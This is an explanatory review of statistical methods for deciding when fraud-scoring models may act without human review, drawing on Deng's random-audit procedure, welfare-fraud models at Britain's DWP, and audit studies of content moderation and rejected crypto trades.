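Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses random audits to decide which score ranges a company should automate at all. The basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose the company will approve payments automatically only if at most 1% of them are fraudulent. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that n random audits would all find legitimate payments is 0.99ⁿ. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 audits without an error support a 1% limit at 95% confidence. In general,

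n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − limit), rounded up

A company that audits 1% of its automatic approvals needs about 29,900 approvals to get 299 audits. It needs more if it wants a stricter limit, tests several cut-offs, or has to allow for change since the audits.

| What the company wants to support | Clean audits needed | Automated cases at a 1% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% limit, one cut-off | 299 | 29,900 |
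| 1% limit, with half of it set aside for change over time | 598 | 59,800 |
| 1% limit, 40 cut-offs each for approving and blocking, first day | 784 | 78,400 |
| The same on the 112th day | 1,723 | 172,300 |
| 0.1% limit, one cut-off | 2,995 | 299,500 |

The third and fourth rows apply Deng's correction for repeated testing. A company that tests 80 cut-offs every day will eventually see an unsafe one pass by luck, so Deng divides the 5% chance of a mistaken pass among all the cut-offs and all future days, giving later days smaller and smaller shares.

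Perfect audit results are also hard to get, even for a safe score range. If 0.5% of the approved payments are fraudulent, which is half the limit, 299 audits will find no fraud only 22% of the time. By Deng's calculation, a single error raises the number of audits required for one cut-off from 299 to about 570.

### Why past audits cannot guarantee today's risk

Suppose the newest audit labels are for payments made three days ago, and none of those payments was fraudulent. The payments the model approves today could all be legitimate too, or they could all be fraudulent because a gang found a way this morning to make stolen cards look ordinary. The company has the same scores and audit results in both cases, so it will make the same decisions.

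Deng proves that, for this reason, no procedure can guarantee any error limit below 100% on today's automated cases unless the company assumes something about how outcomes can change. More audits would not help, since they all come from before the change. Monitoring the scores would not help either, because fraud can increase without changing the payments' scores. This is the identification problem Manski described, except that the outcomes are hidden because they haven't arrived yet.

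The company therefore has to state how fast it thinks the error rate could rise, a figure the procedure cannot confirm. If it states 0.01 percentage points a day and the audit labels are 20 days old on average, it adds 0.2 points to its estimate.

### From audits to a decision

Deng's procedure treats a fraudulent payment as an error for approvals and a legitimate payment as an error for blocks, with a separate limit for each. In every period, the company does the following:

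1. It selects automated payments for audit at random, all with the same known probability.
2. It waits for the labels and uses only those that have matured.
3. For each possible cut-off, it counts the audits and errors in a window of past periods that it chose without looking at the errors.
4. It computes U, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with those counts.
5. It adds an allowance for change, and the score range passes only if the total is within the limit.
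6. It automates the widest range that passes for approving and the widest that passes for blocking, and sends everything else to analysts. If the two ranges overlap, it stops automatic blocking for that period.

The test in the fifth step is

U + L × (average age of the labels) ≤ limit

where L is the assumed fastest rise in the error rate per period. To find U, Deng uses the formula with which Saketos and colleagues found the lowest plausible accuracy of a language model, but solves it for the highest plausible error rate. The right-hand side becomes log(1 ÷ δ), where δ is the chance of a mistaken pass that the company allows for this one test.

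A longer window gives the company more audits but makes them older on average. With a delay of d periods and a window of W periods, their average age is about d + (W − 1)/2.

One of Deng's worked records covers a day with 3,267 online purchases and a 2% limit on fraud among approvals. For scores up to 0.0373, 85 of 6,643 matured audits (1.28%) had found fraud, and the audits' average age was 15 days. U was 1.906%, so the range passed with no allowance for change. The model approved 2,777 purchases and analysts decided the other 490. Of the approved purchases, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent. If the company had assumed that fraud could rise by even 0.007 percentage points a day, the range would have failed and the company would have had to look for a narrower one.

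### Results with simulated audits

Deng simulated these audits on public datasets in which every label was known, by hiding the labels and revealing a random selection of them after a delay. IEEE-CIS contains online purchases, ULB-Worldline contains two days of European card payments, and Elliptic++ contains Bitcoin transactions. The following results assume no drift (L = 0).

| Dataset | Audit rate | Limit on fraud among approvals | Automated | Handled by analysts | Fraud among approvals |
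|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| ULB-Worldline | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Elliptic++ | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

The automated and analysts' shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated payments. Fraud among approvals stayed below the limit on average in all three datasets. But in Elliptic++, the actual error rate exceeded the limit in about a fifth of the periods and actions that Deng checked. Some of this could be chance, because the procedure limits the underlying risk, not the errors in each batch. It could also be due to drift, which Deng assumed was absent in these runs.

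There is much less evidence about blocking. Deng allowed up to 5% of blocked payments to be legitimate, and Elliptic++ was the only dataset that ever had a score range within that limit. It leaves out transactions without a public label, which may be harder to classify.

The automated share of card payments in ULB-Worldline ranged from about 33% to 96% over ten random draws, depending on which audits were chosen, although the payments and the model were the same each time. The limit applies to the number of frauds, not their value. In the same dataset, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved.

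Deng also compared the procedure with a similar one that makes no allowance for old evidence. Deng's procedure required more work from analysts in every dataset, by 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points, and the paper attributes this to taking the age of evidence into account. But the allowance was zero in this comparison, so the extra work must come from another difference, such as how each method corrects for repeated testing.

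Automation fell quickly once Deng assumed that risk could change.

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the limit | IEEE-CIS (days) | ULB-Worldline (hours) | Elliptic++ (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The delay in these runs was three periods, which is three days for the online purchases and three hours for the card payments. A company that waits 60 days for disputes would do far worse. At an assumed rise of 0.5% of the limit per day, the wait alone would use up 30% of the limit. At 1.7% per day it would use up the whole limit, and no number of audits would be enough. An investigator could reach a verdict sooner, but the company would then rely on the investigator's judgement.

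The choice of L is therefore crucial, and the company has little to base it on. Deng tried to derive L from past audits, but each period had too few to rule out jumps of about 8 to 16 times the limit. In a separate stress test, a company that assumed half the true rate of change approved an unsafe range up to 61% of the time. When it assumed one and a half times the true rate, it very rarely approved an unsafe range, but it approved safe ranges only 1.2% of the time, compared with 29.5% when it assumed the correct rate.

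A fourth dataset contained synthetic applications to open bank accounts. Deng had specified in advance that an allowance of 10% of the limit per month should send every application to review, but the procedure still automated 99.2% of them. Only 1.3% of the applications in the test were fraudulent and the limit was 2%, so a company could have approved everyone and stayed within the limit. The high automation rate is therefore weak evidence of the procedure's quality.

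### Too few audits and too many

Analysts decide the payments that the company does not automate and audit some of those it does. If a is the automated share and q the audit rate, their total workload as a share of all payments is

(1 − a) + q × a

Raising the audit rate lowers U, so more score ranges pass and the first term shrinks, but the second term grows. Deng varied the audit rate for the online purchases, again with a three-day delay. The table splits the reported totals using the formula.

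| Audit rate | Payments left to analysts | Audits of automated payments | Total workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% saves analysts more decisions than it adds audits. Above 10%, little is left to automate, so most of the extra audits only add work. The best rate depends on the data. With no delay, it was 20% for both the card payments and the Bitcoin transactions.

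The mean workload for the card payments was 46%, but analysts would have had to review every payment in at least 5% of hours. A fraud team staffed for the average hour could not have followed the policy during those peaks.

### When the audit yields a judgement

Deng's simulated audits always revealed the true label. A real auditor who examines a blocked payment without releasing it can only give an opinion on whether it was fraudulent. Microsoft's system used such opinions as labels, counting a payment as fraudulent if a reviewer rejected it for fraud or the bank sent a chargeback.

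Errors in these opinions can let an unsafe policy pass. Suppose 10% of blocked payments are legitimate, but auditors recognise only 40% of those. The measured error rate will be 4%, within Deng's 5% limit. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), which deals with online platforms, treats disagreement between auditors as a source of risk in itself. Having two auditors judge some of the same cases would reveal disagreement but not errors they both make.

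Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does something close to random audits. It uses a model to pick out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive a mixture of high-risk requests and a random control group, and are not told that a model chose any of them, so that its risk assessment doesn't influence theirs. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection.

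However, the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the employee refused payment. If staff tend to refuse some honest claimants, those referrals will be counted as correct too. The comparison can still reveal some problems. The department decided to retrain the model after finding that, for some age groups, it referred more requests but staff were less likely to refuse them.

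The published figures also do not show how much fraud the model misses. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. The department estimates that fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 totalled between £0 and £60 million.

In content moderation, checking only flagged posts can miss many errors. *QUEST* (2021), a study of moderation at Facebook, suggests sending human reviewers a sample of the posts that classifiers have flagged. This can reveal harmless posts that were flagged, but not harmful posts that the classifiers overlooked. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) checked for both kinds of error on the social network Bluesky. By majority vote, the study's annotators judged 83.7% of the posts that the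 service had labelled to be unsafe. But in a random sample of all posts, the service had caught only 22.2% of the unsafe ones. Both figures treat the annotators' judgments as correct.

### Following trades that a system refused

In some markets, a company can see what happened after a rejection without taking any risk. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) studied an automated system that trades newly launched cryptocurrency tokens and rejects most of the tokens it considers. A rejected token still has a public price, which a second program can record with few resources.

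Over nearly nine days in April 2026, the system made 2,997 rejections involving 457 tokens, but only 1,455 of the rejections (48.55%) had a matching price record. Coverage also varied by rejection reason, from 33% for the most common reason to 72% for another. An analyst who compared the rejection rules using only the matched records would therefore have a new selection problem, caused by the incomplete follow-up.

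In October 2026, Kamat added a note correcting the original account of how this happened. The data did not come from the sampling schedule described in the paper. The tracking program started almost a day late, which left 731 rejections without early records. It also kept only one record per token, so a new rejection of the same token ended the follow-up of the previous one. Once the program was running, all 894 rejections that were not followed by another of the same token within 10.5 minutes had a price record. Better record-keeping could therefore have closed most of the gap, but it could not do the same for blocked payments or refused loans.

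A token's price after the system rejects it doesn't show exactly what a trade would have earned. Buying the token could have pushed its price up, and the system might not have found a buyer when it wanted to sell. Kamat therefore reports only how prices moved and makes no claim about missed profit. The difference between the recorded price change and the result of a trade should be small if the order is tiny compared with the market, but newly launched tokens often have few buyers and sellers.
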